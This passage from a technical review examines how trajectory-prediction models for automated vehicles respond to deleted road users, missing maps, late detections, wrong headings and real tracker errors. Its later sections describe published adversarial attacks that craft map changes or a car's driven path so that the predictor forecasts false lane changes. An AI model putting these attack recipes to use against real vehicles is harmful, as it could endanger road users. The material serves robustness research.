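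The last explanation is that the neighbours influence how a model distributes its six paths. The paths do not have to include a left turn, a right turn and a path straight ahead, and several may go in the same direction at different speeds. In one of the worst cases, the recorded vehicle turned right, and SceneTransformer predicted the turn only when the irrelevant road users were present. Losing the correct manoeuvre can raise the minADE by metres, and gaining it can lower the minADE just as much. This would account for both the very large changes and the many improvements, although a few examples are not enough to tell how much of the total it explains.

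### Objections to the labels

Jost and colleagues call the labels subjective and too costly to collect for large datasets. Roelofs and colleagues also acknowledge the subjectivity, since drivers differ in what they respond to. They count a road user as causal if even one of five people marked it, so the non-causal deletion is fairly unlikely to remove a road user that mattered. The same rule makes the causal group less certain. Nearly a quarter of the road users in it have only one vote, so deleting the group also removes some that probably had no influence.

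A more serious problem is that the labels leave out indirect influence. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to reason about chains of influence, and they give the example of five cars queued in front of the automated vehicle. If the first car brakes, the car directly ahead of the automated vehicle may eventually brake too, but labellers only have to mark that last car as causal. The test then deletes the other four. Without them, the remaining car would have had no reason to brake and the automated vehicle would have driven on, so the recorded future is no longer correct for the altered scene.

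Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, make this objection and add another: the labellers judged road users one at a time, but the test deletes them as a group. If two pedestrians stand side by side in front of a car, removing one changes nothing because the other still blocks the way, but removing both lets the car go. Read literally, the instructions would have labellers mark neither pedestrian as causal. A labeller would surely mark both, and Roelofs and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they preferred human judgement to algorithms that remove one road user at a time. Labellers could still miss less obvious combinations.

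To find out how often this happens, one needs to know what the target would have done in the altered scene. No recording can show this, so Rahimi and colleagues simulated groups of pedestrians who steer around each other. They could then run a scene again without some of the pedestrians. The true effect of removing a group $R$ is the average distance between the target's two paths:

$$E_R = \lVert y_{\varnothing} - y_{R} \rVert$$

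Here $y_{\varnothing}$ is the target's future in the full scene and $y_R$ is its future without the group. Removing more than two pedestrians often changed the target's path, even though each was non-causal on its own.

If the same happens in the Waymo scenes, the benchmark makes a predictor that correctly adapts to the missing group look fragile and one that does not respond look robust. But simulated pedestrians in an open area are a poor guide to how often this happens in traffic. They had about 12 neighbours on average, of whom only 1.3 were non-causal, whereas most neighbours in the Waymo recordings are non-causal and many are far away or parked. Rahimi and colleagues also acknowledge that their restrictions on what each pedestrian can see may produce unnatural paths.

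### Are models already robust to irrelevant neighbours?

Rahimi and colleagues then tested six predictors on their simulated scenes, deleting one pedestrian at a time and comparing how far the forecast moved with how far the target's true path moved. The average difference was 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal pedestrians, 0.33 to 0.72 for those who influenced the target directly, and 0.35 to 0.72 for those who influenced it only through others. They conclude that recent models are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their main weakness is that they underestimate the influence of relevant ones, especially when it is indirect.

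The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. Removing a pedestrian who has no influence hardly changes the true path, so a model that ignores everyone scores almost perfectly on the non-causal deletions, though it would have large errors on the causal ones. A small error for non-causal pedestrians therefore does not show that a model can tell who is irrelevant.

The two studies also disagree less than they appear to. When a single non-causal pedestrian was deleted, the errors were 8% to 18% of the models' ADE. In the Waymo test with equal numbers deleted, the absolute change was 8% to 16% of the original minADE. These are different measures, but both are smaller than the 25% to 38% that Roelofs and colleagues found when all non-causal road users were missing. Rahimi and colleagues did not test such large deletions, so their result does not contradict that finding.

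The smaller deletion also partly addresses the concern about unnatural scenes. Removing about an eighth of the road users leaves a plausible street scene and should weaken the group effects. The forecasts still changed, but by far less than the headline figures.

### Later results on the same labels

In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) used the labels to test MTR, a transformer from 2022, and their own model, CRiTIC. CRiTIC uses a network to estimate which road users influence which others, and blocks information from the rest. Jost and colleagues tested MTR and EDA, a model from 2023. The percentages below are the mean absolute change in minADE divided by the original minADE.

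| Model | Tested by | All non-causal deleted | Causal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Roelofs and colleagues | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 25.7% | 31.1% |
| MTR | Ahmadi and colleagues | 21.5% | not reported |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links kept | Ahmadi and colleagues | 16.0% | not reported |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links kept | Ahmadi and colleagues | 9.9% | not reported |
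| MTR | Jost and colleagues | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| EDA | Jost and colleagues | 17.0% | 72.7% |

The two results for MTR differ by almost nine percentage points. Jost and colleagues trained the model five times, and their results had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the gap probably exists because the two groups trained or evaluated the model differently. Small differences between results from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

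When CRiTIC kept 4% of the links between road users, it was less than half as sensitive as MTR, but it was also less accurate on both the original and the altered scenes. Its minADE rose from 0.389 m to 0.399 m after the deletion, while MTR's rose from 0.339 m to 0.360 m. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that a model without any information about its neighbours would count as 100% robust in this test, and they recommend judging robustness together with how much a model uses its neighbours.

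Jost and colleagues tested the removal of both causal and non-causal road users, and their results are more encouraging. MTR and EDA responded four to five times as strongly to the loss of causal road users as to the loss of non-causal ones, whereas the two responses were nearly equal for the models in the original study. However, MTR and EDA are older than the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so these results don't show how models such as Parallel ModeSeq would respond.

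A strong response to relevant road users is not necessarily a correct one. Jost and colleagues examined this with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among those who contributed to it. For a neighbour $i$ in a set $N$ of neighbours, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's error when it receives only the neighbours in $S$. In other words, one adds the neighbours to an empty scene in every possible order and averages the change in error when $i$ arrives. A negative value means that $i$ improves the forecast. The method also handles the two pedestrians who block a car together, since each receives half the credit. Computing every order would take too long, so the researchers used a random sample.

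They calculated these values for five separately trained copies of MTR. Causal road users improved the forecast only slightly more often than expected by chance, and many made it worse. Non-causal ones helped or harmed it about as often as expected by chance. Which neighbours were helpful also varied substantially between copies of QEANet that differed only in their random starting point.

Forecasts improved in many scenes after a deletion, and Jost and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from keeping only the helpful neighbours. QEANet's minADE was 1.053 m with all neighbours, 1.116 m with none and 0.961 m with only the helpful ones, so the harmful neighbours cancelled more than half of the possible benefit. The corresponding values for MTR were 0.700 m, 0.893 m and 0.695 m, so harmful neighbours raised its average error by only 0.005 m. No vehicle could make this selection on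 the road, because identifying the helpful neighbours requires knowing the true future. Some of them may also have moved the forecast towards the recorded path by luck.

Navarro and colleagues found larger losses in average accuracy with the same labels. On their BackgroundAgents benchmark, minADE rose by 24% for MTR, 30% for AutoBot and 35% for SceneTransformer. However, the benchmark's altered scenes also seem to be harder in other ways. Wayformer's minADE rose by 23% on that benchmark, but by only 3% when Roelofs and colleagues compared the same scenes with and without the non-causal road users.

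## Missing maps, late detections and wrong headings

In their 2023 benchmark, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues studied three faults they had seen while running prediction models in a vehicle: missing maps, late detections and wrong headings. They tested a constant-velocity model and three neural networks trained on unaltered Waymo recordings, first on unaltered test scenes and then on copies with one fault each. Unlike deleting a parked car, these faults do not change the street itself, so the recorded future remains the correct answer in every copy. The table gives the minADE in metres over eight seconds.

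| Model | Unaltered | No map | Last observation only | Heading wrong by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| LSTM | 5.16 | unaffected | 9.44 (+83%) | 23.45 (+354%) |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 (+111%) | 3.96 (+185%) | 18.74 (+1,248%) |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 (+72%) | 2.49 (+86%) | 20.70 (+1,445%) |

These averages mostly describe vehicles, which make up 86% of the targets. The benchmark does not give separate results for the three groups. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers only 11 m in eight seconds, so the same fault will usually cause a much smaller error in metres for a pedestrian than for a car.

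### A missing map

In this test, the researchers removed all road information, which left MotionCNN's three road image layers empty and gave MultiPath++ no lanes. Both models still received the past trajectories of the target and its neighbours. MotionCNN's error rose by 110.8% and MultiPath++'s by 71.6%, but both stayed well below the LSTM's. The LSTM never uses a map, but it also outputs only a single path.

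In one example, MultiPath++ predicted paths that left the road. Some such errors are unavoidable, since a model without a map has no information about a bend 50 m ahead. But neither network had been trained on scenes without a map, and both did much better once the researchers trained them on such scenes.

Results for two other predictors allow the two effects to be estimated separately. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) gave empty maps to LaPred, which takes lanes as lists of points, and AgentFormer, which takes the map as an image. They tested each model on nuScenes before and after further training with empty maps.

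| Model | minADE with map | Empty map, no further training | Empty map, further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | 1.237 m | 2.385 m | 1.654 m |
| AgentFormer | 1.851 m | 2.747 m | 1.966 m |

Without the map, LaPred's error rose by 1.15 m, and further training removed 0.73 m of that. Most of the increase therefore came from the unfamiliar input, and at most 0.42 m came from the loss of the map itself. The same is true of AgentFormer, where the loss of the map accounts for at most 0.12 m of a 0.90 m increase.

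The same study included two end-to-end models, ViP3D and UniAD, each trained jointly to process camera images and forecast motion. ViP3D's minADE was 3.540 m both with and without the map, and UniAD's rose only from 1.842 m to 1.908 m when the map was removed. Xu, Chambon and colleagues conclude that ViP3D does not use its map at all and that UniAD hardly does, although by change in error these are the most robust models in the study.

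A faulty map can be worse for a predictor than an empty one. Some vehicles build their maps while driving, and these maps contain errors and gaps. When AgentFormer received maps from two camera-based mapping systems, LaRa and SimpleBEV, its minADE was 3.246 m and 3.128 m, higher than with no map. After further training on these maps, its error fell to 1.916 m and 1.856 m, close to the original 1.851 m. LaPred gained less from further training on maps from a third system, MapTR. Its error was then 1.670 m, slightly worse than the 1.654 m it reached after training with empty maps. Xu, Chambon and colleagues judge that maps built while driving cannot yet replace carefully prepared ones. Their results clearly support this for LaPred, but only weakly for AgentFormer.

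### A late detection

When a self-driving vehicle first detects a car emerging from behind a lorry, it has no record of the car's earlier movement. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the most recent observation.

MotionCNN's predictions worsened most because it infers speed from the spacing between past positions, which it can't do with only one position. A car at a given spot could be stationary or travelling at 15 m/s, and after eight seconds those two possibilities are 120 m apart. MultiPath++ still receives the current speed as a number, but it loses the step-to-step changes in position, heading and speed that would show that a car is braking or starting to turn.

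The LSTM's error was 9.44 m, compared with 8.83 m for constant velocity. The LSTM still received the position and velocity that constant velocity uses, so at least 0.61 m of its error was avoidable. MultiPath++ also predicted some paths that left the road, even though it had the complete map.

This test is milder than a real late detection in one respect. The one remaining observation comes from Waymo's cleaned tracks and includes an accurate speed and heading. Perception software that has just detected a car may estimate its speed poorly, which would make constant-velocity predictions less accurate too.

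More recent models are no less sensitive to a missing past. In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two strong predictors, QCNet and DeMo, on Argoverse 2, a collection of 11-second driving recordings at 10 Hz. They removed the identities that link detections of the same road user over time, so the predictors no longer had a past trajectory for the target. QCNet's minADE rose from 0.65 m to 2.00 m (an increase of 208%), and DeMo's rose from 0.61 m to 2.09 m (243%). Both increases are larger than any in the late-detection test on Waymo data, although the datasets differ too much for a close comparison.

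Most of that increase was avoidable too. QCNet's minADE was 0.77 m after further training with randomly hidden pasts. HiMAP, the model Xu, Yang and colleagues propose, reached 0.68 m by reconstructing the target's past from the unlinked detections. However, those detections came from the dataset's own tracks, so their positions were more accurate than a real detector's would be.

A late detection is also a temporary fault. QCNet needed about 1.3 seconds of tracking history before its ADE fell below HiMAP's. Vehicles in the data travel 10.7 m on average in that time, and fast ones more than 30 m. The models in the Waymo benchmark use only one second of history, so they would have a full input one second after the first detection. That second can still matter a great deal if the car has just appeared from a side street.

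### A wrong heading

The largest errors came when Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues added 90 degrees to the target's last observed heading without changing its positions. The errors arise because that heading is used to rotate the whole scene into the target's frame.

In the earlier example, the target drives north and a second car is 20 m straight ahead. If the heading wrongly points west, the rotation puts the second car at (0, −20), which is 20 m to the right. The target's position one second ago, 5 m to the south, ends up 5 m to the left. In this frame the target faces forwards but appears to have slid sideways, along a lane that runs from left to right.

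Cars in the training data almost always move the way they face, so the network predicts that this one will go forwards. In street coordinates, that forecast goes west while the car continues north. The constant-velocity model is not affected because it takes the velocity in each direction directly as input and never uses the heading.

Suppose the road user moves at 5 m/s and the model predicts the right speed but a direction at a right angle to the true one. After $t$ seconds the true position is $(5t, 0)$ and the predicted one is $(0, 5t)$, so the distance between them is

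$$d(t) = \sqrt{(5t)^2 + (5t)^2} = 5\sqrt{2}\,t \approx 7.07\,t$$

After eight seconds the forecast is 56.6 m off. The Waymo test averages the error over 80 steps from 0.1 to 8 seconds. The mean time is 4.05 seconds, so the average displacement error (ADE) is 7.07 m/s × 4.05 s ≈ 28.6 m. A forecast that the road user will not move would have a lower ADE of 5 m/s × 4.05 s ≈ 20.3 m.

The measured averages of 18.7 to 23.5 m are of the same order as the calculation. They need not match it exactly, because the targets move at different speeds and two of the models output several paths. All three networks did much worse than constant velocity, and the two models that did best on unaltered data lost their entire advantage.

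For a general heading error $\varphi$ and speed $v$, the distance becomes

$$d(t) = 2\,v\,t\,\sin(\varphi/2)$$

At 5 m/s over eight seconds, this gives:

| Heading error | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 5° | 1.8 m | 3.5 m |
| 10° | 3.5 m | 7.0 m |
| 30° | 10.5 m | 20.7 m |
| 90° | 28.6 m | 56.6 m |

If the model followed the false heading exactly, an error of 5 degrees would thus add more than the whole minADE of MultiPath++ on unaltered data. But a model that follows the lane will partly correct its direction when the error is small, because the lane in the rotated scene still points almost straight ahead.

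The 90-degree test is a stress case and does not model sensor noise, because it applies the same error to every target, while real heading errors vary in size and direction. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues saw larger heading errors in their vehicle than they expected, but they do not report their size or frequency. The 1,445% increase therefore measures the effect of such an error if it reaches the predictor, not the average loss of accuracy on the road. A simple check would also catch many errors of this size, since no car can turn 90 degrees in a tenth of a second.

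Unlike a late detection, the wrong heading destroys very little information. It rotates the map, the neighbours and the target's past by the same angle, so their positions relative to one another remain correct. A network could work out a moving target's true direction from its past positions. The original training had not required these networks to do this, and almost all of the increase in error disappeared once their training included the same offset.

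### When worse input gives a better forecast

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found that removing the map lowered the error in several scenes, and removing past data lowered it in a significant number. They suggest that the models cannot learn the true relationships between the elements of a scene.

This is possible, but a model that uses its map correctly would also produce such cases. Suppose 90% of cars at one location follow the lane and 10% turn into a driveway that the map does not show. With the map, the model predicts that cars will stay in the lane, and its error is 1 m for those that do and 6 m for those that turn off. Without the map, it spreads its predicted paths more widely, and its error is 3 m for both groups.

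| | Follows the lane (90%) | Turns into the driveway (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With map | 1 m | 6 m | 1.5 m |
| Without map | 3 m | 3 m | 3.0 m |

In this invented example, the map halves the average error, but one forecast in ten is more accurate without it. More information makes a good forecast better on average, but an unusual driver can still do what that information made unlikely. Scoring only the closest of several predicted paths makes these improvements more common, because any change that spreads the paths out will sometimes put one of them nearer to the recorded path.

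A category of scenes in which the map regularly makes the forecasts worse would be stronger evidence of a fault. For instance, if a model did better without the map at most roundabouts, chance and unusual drivers would be unlikely explanations. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues leave examining these cases more closely to future work.

### Small map changes found by search

An attacker could alter the map slightly instead of removing it. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) searched for the small map changes that harm the forecast most. They assume the attacker can access the server from which vehicles download their maps. The real road stays the same, so the altered map is degraded data chosen adversarially.

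They tested four models on 9,040 road users from the nuScenes validation data. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer use map images of 100 by 100 pixels, while PGP and LaPred use lanes made of points. The search had to stay within one of three limits:

- change each pixel by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- switch at most 50 pixels between 0 and 1;
- move each lane point by at most 1 m in each coordinate.

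The white-box version uses the model's gradients, which show how the error $L$ (here ADE plus FDE) would respond to a small change in each map value. Starting from the true map $x_0$, it repeats the step

$$x_{m+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_m + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\bigr)$$

up to 100 times. The sign says whether to raise or lower each value, $\alpha$ is a tenth of the permitted change, and $\Pi$ cuts back any value that has gone past the limit. The black-box version needs only the model's forecasts. It tries out many candidate changes at once and moves them towards the most harmful ones found so far.

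| Model | Original ADE | White-box, gradual changes | White-box, switched pixels | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 m | 4.43 m | 3.45 m | 2.71 m |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 m | 2.59 m | 2.31 m | 1.70 m |
| PGP | 0.94 m | 1.61 m | not applicable | 1.26 m |
| LaPred | 1.22 m | 1.73 m | not applicable | 1.41 m |

Zheng and colleagues summarise their results as a 29% to 110% increase in prediction error. Both figures are averages over the white-box and black-box attacks, but the 29% is the increase in LaPred's ADE and the 110% is the increase in PGP's FDE. PGP's ADE rose by 53% on average. The averages also combine attackers with very different access to the model. The white-box search raised the ADE of Trajectron++ by 87%, while the black-box search raised it by only 14%.

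The small crafted changes raised AgentFormer's ADE by 79%, while the empty map in the other nuScenes study raised its minADE by only 48%. LaPred showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 42% for the crafted changes and 93% for the empty map. The comparison is rough because the studies had different set-ups, but it shows that the size of a change to the map does not reliably predict its effect.

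Much of the attack's effect depends on very fine patterns in the map. On a subset of ten scenes, the attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 1.31 m to 2.05 m, and a filter that removes details smaller than 3 by 3 pixels brought it back to 1.32 m. A map stored as zeros and ones could not contain changes of 0.03. The filter is a less convincing defence against an attacker who knows about it and could search for larger patterns that survive it.

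Smoothing the lanes worked less well for the models that use points. PGP's ADE on the same ten scenes rose from 0.80 m to 1.35 m under attack, and smoothing reduced it to 1.12 m. LaPred already has a layer that combines neighbouring lane points, which seems to protect it. When Zheng and colleagues removed the layer and retrained the model, the attack raised its ADE by 108% instead of 55%.

These errors are poor estimates of those an ordinary faulty map would cause. A surveying mistake might move a whole lane by a metre, but it would not shift every point in the direction that most increases one particular network's error. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much of the increase comes from the search, but Zheng and colleagues report no such test.

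### Predictions from real detectors and trackers

A more direct way to measure the effect of faulty data is to run a detector and a tracker on recorded sensor data and give the predictor their output. Xu, Chambon and colleagues did this on nuScenes with seven perception systems. A tracker assigns its own identities, so they first had to match each tracked road user to a real one. They accepted a match if the two current positions were within 2 m of each other.

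They also needed a measure that counts missed road users, since the minADE covers only those the detector found. Under their main measure, forecasting average precision (mAPf), a forecast is correct only if the detected position is within 2 m of the true one and the best path ends within 4 m of the true end point. Missed road users and false detections lower the score. The table shows some of their results, with each tracker's average position error.

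| Source of the past trajectories | Position error | LaPred minADE | LaPred mAPf | AgentFormer minADE | AgentFormer mAPf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-checked tracks | 0 m | 1.213 m | 0.757 | 1.885 m | 0.343 |
| True positions, tracker's identities | 0.001 m | 1.353 m | 0.730 | 1.934 m | 0.317 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 0.244 m | 1.596 m | 0.285 | 2.102 m | 0.112 |
| VoxelNext (lidar) | 0.263 m | 1.669 m | 0.317 | 2.134 m | 0.096 |
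| UniAD (cameras) | 0.471 m | 2.142 m | 0.180 | 2.530 m | 0.069 |
| MUTR3D, smaller version (cameras) | 0.607 m | 2.237 m | 0.152 | 3.993 m | 0.042 |

With real perception output, LaPred's minADE rose by between 32% and 84%, less than many of the increases in the synthetic tests. But its mAPf fell by more than half even with the best tracker. Many road users were missing from the input, and minADE does not count them.

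Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Valeo4Cast* that a worse detector can even lower the minADE by missing the road users that are hardest to predict. Conversely, *Divide and Merge* (2025) describes an end-to-end system with better detection but no improvement in the minADE for cars, possibly because the additional cars it detected were distant or partly hidden. The tests by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues cannot show the effect of missing a road user entirely, because every target has at least one observation.

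Removing every identity, as in the HiMAP test, tripled QCNet's error, but replacing the true identities with those of a real tracker raised LaPred's minADE by only 12% and AgentFormer's by 3% (second row of the table). Trackers occasionally confuse two cars but rarely lose every identity at once. When Xu, Chambon and colleagues simulated each type of error separately, wrong positions did the most harm and swapped identities did less.

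### How closely synthetic faults match real ones

If synthetic errors resembled real ones, training on either should help a predictor about equally. Xu, Chambon and colleagues trained one version of LaPred on past trajectories with random position shifts and others on the output of a particular tracker. The table shows the change in minADE when each version received real tracker output. Negative numbers are improvements.

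| Tracker used in the test | After training with random shifts | After training on that tracker's output |
|---|---|---|
| VoxelNext | +0.186 m | −0.142 m |
| UniAD | −0.166 m | −0.534 m |
| MUTR3D, larger version | −0.034 m | −0.135 m |

Training on real output helped more than training on random shifts in all three cases. The random shifts made the forecasts worse for VoxelNext, so they evidently missed something about the real errors. Xu, Chambon and colleagues describe even the gains from real output as slight, because mAPf rose by no more than 0.022. But mAPf had little room to improve, because a predictor cannot recover a car that the detector missed. Training on UniAD's output closed more than half of the minADE gap to human-checked tracks.

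Valeo4Cast benefited far more from the same approach. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues trained MTR on the output of their own detector and tracker for Argoverse 2, and its ADE fell from 1.97 m to 0.60 m. Part of this improvement is unrelated to perception errors, since the earlier training data contained few stationary objects and the test data contained many. The detector may also explain some of the difference. Perception systems usually perform better on the scenes they were trained on, so their output there contains too few errors for a predictor to learn from. MapTR, for example, scored 94.7 on its training scenes and 62.8 on new ones. The Valeo4Cast detector was trained on only a tenth of the training data, so its output on the rest was probably closer to its output on new scenes.

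Real errors are also likely to persist from one moment to the next because trackers smooth their estimates, as Da Silva Martins et al. note in their work on pedestrians. Noise drawn separately for each time step doesn't persist in this way, and errors of the same size can have very different effects depending on how they change over time. At 10 Hz, an error of half a metre forward followed by one of half a metre backward makes a car appear to move 10 m/s slower than it does. A constant error of half a metre shifts the whole forecast by half a metre but doesn't change the car's apparent speed. If a forward error grows by half a metre over one second, the car appears to move 0.5 m/s too fast, and a constant-velocity forecast will be a further 4 m off after eight seconds.

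Perception faults also tend to occur together, but the Waymo benchmark tests them one at a time. A distant, half-hidden car, for example, is likely to have a short observed history, an inaccurate position and an unreliable heading. Ettinger and colleagues also mention that the tracks vehicles produce while driving may split one road user into several or merge several into one, which none of the three synthetic tests covers.

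Researchers have begun to work with less idealised data. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) trains and tests predictors on motion estimates computed directly from sensor measurements. The Argoverse 2 challenge that Valeo4Cast won in 2024 scores forecasts made from raw sensor data. Even so, the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls for a benchmark that tests predictors under realistic conditions.

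Some of the newest tests still use synthetic noise, but its size is chosen more carefully. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) tests DeMo++, one of the ten best models on Argoverse 2, with position noise that grows with distance from the observing vehicle. It also simulates noise in positions received by radio from other vehicles (V2X). In an example from *Mind the Noise* (2026), the forecasts of DeMo++ hardly changed at low levels of V2X noise but left the road at high levels.

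The simulated noise for the vehicle's own sensors has a standard deviation of 0.001 times the distance, or 5 cm at 50 m and 20 cm at 200 m. In the nuScenes study, average position errors were 24 to 32 cm for the lidar trackers and 47 to 64 cm for the camera-based ones. If those trackers are typical, the simulated noise is several times too small at the distances where a wrong forecast is most dangerous.

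## Past trajectories crafted to mislead the predictor

Missing maps and late detections are accidental, but someone could deliberately drive near an automated vehicle in a way that makes its predictor fail. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for the small changes to a car's past path that harm the forecast most. Their attack, which several later studies use as a baseline, raised the ADE by 167% on average.

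### The assumed attacker

The attacker controls a car near the automated vehicle, whose predictor makes a new forecast for that car at every time step. The attacker calculates a path in advance for a chosen period of a few seconds, then follows it exactly, for example by letting software control the car. The car might drive straight in its lane while small variations in its path make the predictor forecast a lane change. The automated vehicle then brakes to let the car in, and may be hit from behind.

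A white-box attacker needs all the parameters of the predictor, while a black-box attacker only needs to run it and see its forecasts. Both also need to know where the surrounding traffic will be during the attack. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the recorded positions. In a more realistic test on 75 scenes, the attacker had to forecast these positions. The resulting errors were 95% as large, so having to forecast the traffic hardly weakens the attack.

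### Six objectives

The search needs a quantity to maximise. ADE and FDE count errors in every direction, but an attacker who wants to fake a lane change needs the forecast to move sideways. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the average deviation to the left, to the right, forwards and backwards. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted position, $y_t$ the true one and $u_t$ an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction, the deviation over $T$ steps is

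$$D_u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{y}_t - y_t)\cdot u_t$$

For example, if the predicted positions are 1, 2 and 3 m to the left of the true ones, the leftward deviation is 2 m and the rightward deviation is −2 m. A forecast that is 1 m too far left at one step and 1 m too far right at the next has a deviation of zero, although its ADE is 1 m.

Zhang and colleagues think an average deviation of more than 1.85 m, half the width of a lane, is likely to affect the automated vehicle's decisions. The last predicted position is then probably in a different lane.

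### Limits on the crafted path

No position may move by more than 1 m. A car 1.7 m wide in the centre of a 3.7 m lane has exactly 1 m of space on each side, so it stays in its lane. The speed, the acceleration and the rate at which the acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of their average in the dataset. These are the resulting maximum values:

| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along the path (m/s²) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Its rate of change along the path (m/s³) | Its rate of change sideways (m/s³) |
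|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 21.1 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The ApolloScape limit of 9.9 m/s² is about the hardest a car can brake on a dry road, so it excludes very little. Limits taken from the data also do not guarantee that a real car could follow the path.

When a candidate set of displacements $\Delta$ breaks a limit, the search multiplies all of them by the same factor $\theta$. It uses the largest $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for which $H + \theta\Delta$ meets every limit, where $H$ is the recorded past trajectory. For example, if a candidate moves one position by 2 m and the others by 0.6 m, and breaks only the 1 m limit, then $\theta$ is 0.5 and the displacements become 1 m and 0.3 m.

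This rule is simple, but a single position that breaks a limit weakens the changes to all the others, so the search may miss stronger attacks that the limits would allow.

### Gradient search and swarm search

The white-box attack uses projected gradient descent. It starts with random displacements and repeats four steps up to 100 times:

1. Shrink the displacements until they meet the limits, and add them to the recorded past.
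2. Run the predictor on the altered past and calculate the chosen error.
3. Use the model's gradients to calculate how the error would respond to a small change in each coordinate.
4. Move each coordinate a little in the direction that increases the error.

In simplified form, with $E$ as the chosen error and $\alpha$ as the step size, one round is

$$\Delta_{m+1} = \theta_m\Delta_m + \alpha\,\nabla_{\Delta} E(H + \theta_m\Delta_m)$$

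The attack keeps the most harmful displacements it finds. The map attack by Zheng and colleagues worked in much the same way, but cut back each map value separately instead of shrinking them all together.

The black-box attack uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. It maintains ten candidates, called particles, each a complete set of displacements. In every round the search runs the predictor on each candidate and records its error. Candidate $i$ then moves towards the best displacements it has had so far, $b_i$, and towards the best that any candidate has had, $g$:

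$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1 (b_i - \Delta_i) + c_2 r_2 (g - \Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i + v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the candidate's current movement, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the constants $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ (1.0, 0.5 and 0.3) weight each term. Ten candidates and up to 100 rounds require up to about 1,000 runs of the predictor.

The two searches did about equally well on ApolloScape, though the gradient search needed smaller displacements. But in the map attack, the white-box search did far more harm than the black-box one. The difference probably comes from the number of values to search, which is 12 coordinates for six past positions and 10,000 pixels for a 100 by 100 map image. Keeping a predictor's internals secret therefore gives little protection against crafted trajectories if the attacker can run the model.

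### How far the forecasts moved

Zhang and colleagues attacked three models. FQA uses only positions, GRIP++ also uses headings, and Trajectron++ also uses quantities such as speed, and one version adds a map. The researchers drew 100 scenes from each dataset and forecast three seconds ahead on ApolloScape, five on NGSIM and six on nuScenes. Trajectron++ outputs several paths, but they scored only the most probable one, so the errors are ADE rather than minADE. An attack can therefore succeed by only changing which path the model ranks first.

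| Dataset | Model | Original ADE | ADE under white-box attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | FQA | 2.37 m | 5.64 m | 138% |
| ApolloScape | GRIP++ | 1.97 m | 7.14 m | 262% |
| ApolloScape | Trajectron++ | 1.31 m | 7.11 m | 443% |
| NGSIM | FQA | 5.44 m | 7.05 m | 30% |
| NGSIM | GRIP++ | 7.29 m | 9.24 m | 27% |
| NGSIM | Trajectron++ | 2.31 m | 9.64 m | 317% |
| nuScenes | FQA | 5.28 m | 7.83 m | 48% |
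| nuScenes | GRIP++ | 5.46 m | 8.32 m | 52% |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++, no map | 5.31 m | 8.73 m | 64% |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++, with map | 2.69 m | 6.81 m | 153% |

Zhang and colleagues report average increases of 167% for ADE and 150% for FDE. (The increases in the table average 153%, so the researchers probably averaged differently.) The spread is more informative than the average. The attack more than quintupled Trajectron++'s error on ApolloScape, while FQA and GRIP++ lost less than a third of their accuracy on NGSIM, where the limits on acceleration are tight and the original errors were large.

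In the directional attacks, the average deviation was 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m along the path, and the deviation exceeded 1.85 m, half a lane width, in 62.2% of attacks. This percentage includes deviations that existed before the attack. For example, GRIP++ already placed the cars in NGSIM 5.30 m too far back on average. Half a lane width is a natural threshold for sideways deviations, but a car that is 1.85 m further ahead than predicted is still in the same lane.

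The attack also works with much smaller displacements. With a limit of 0.2 m, it raised ADE on ApolloScape by 86% and FDE by 80%, compared with 239% and 206% at the original 1 m limit. The deviation exceeded 1.85 m in 27% of the attacks.

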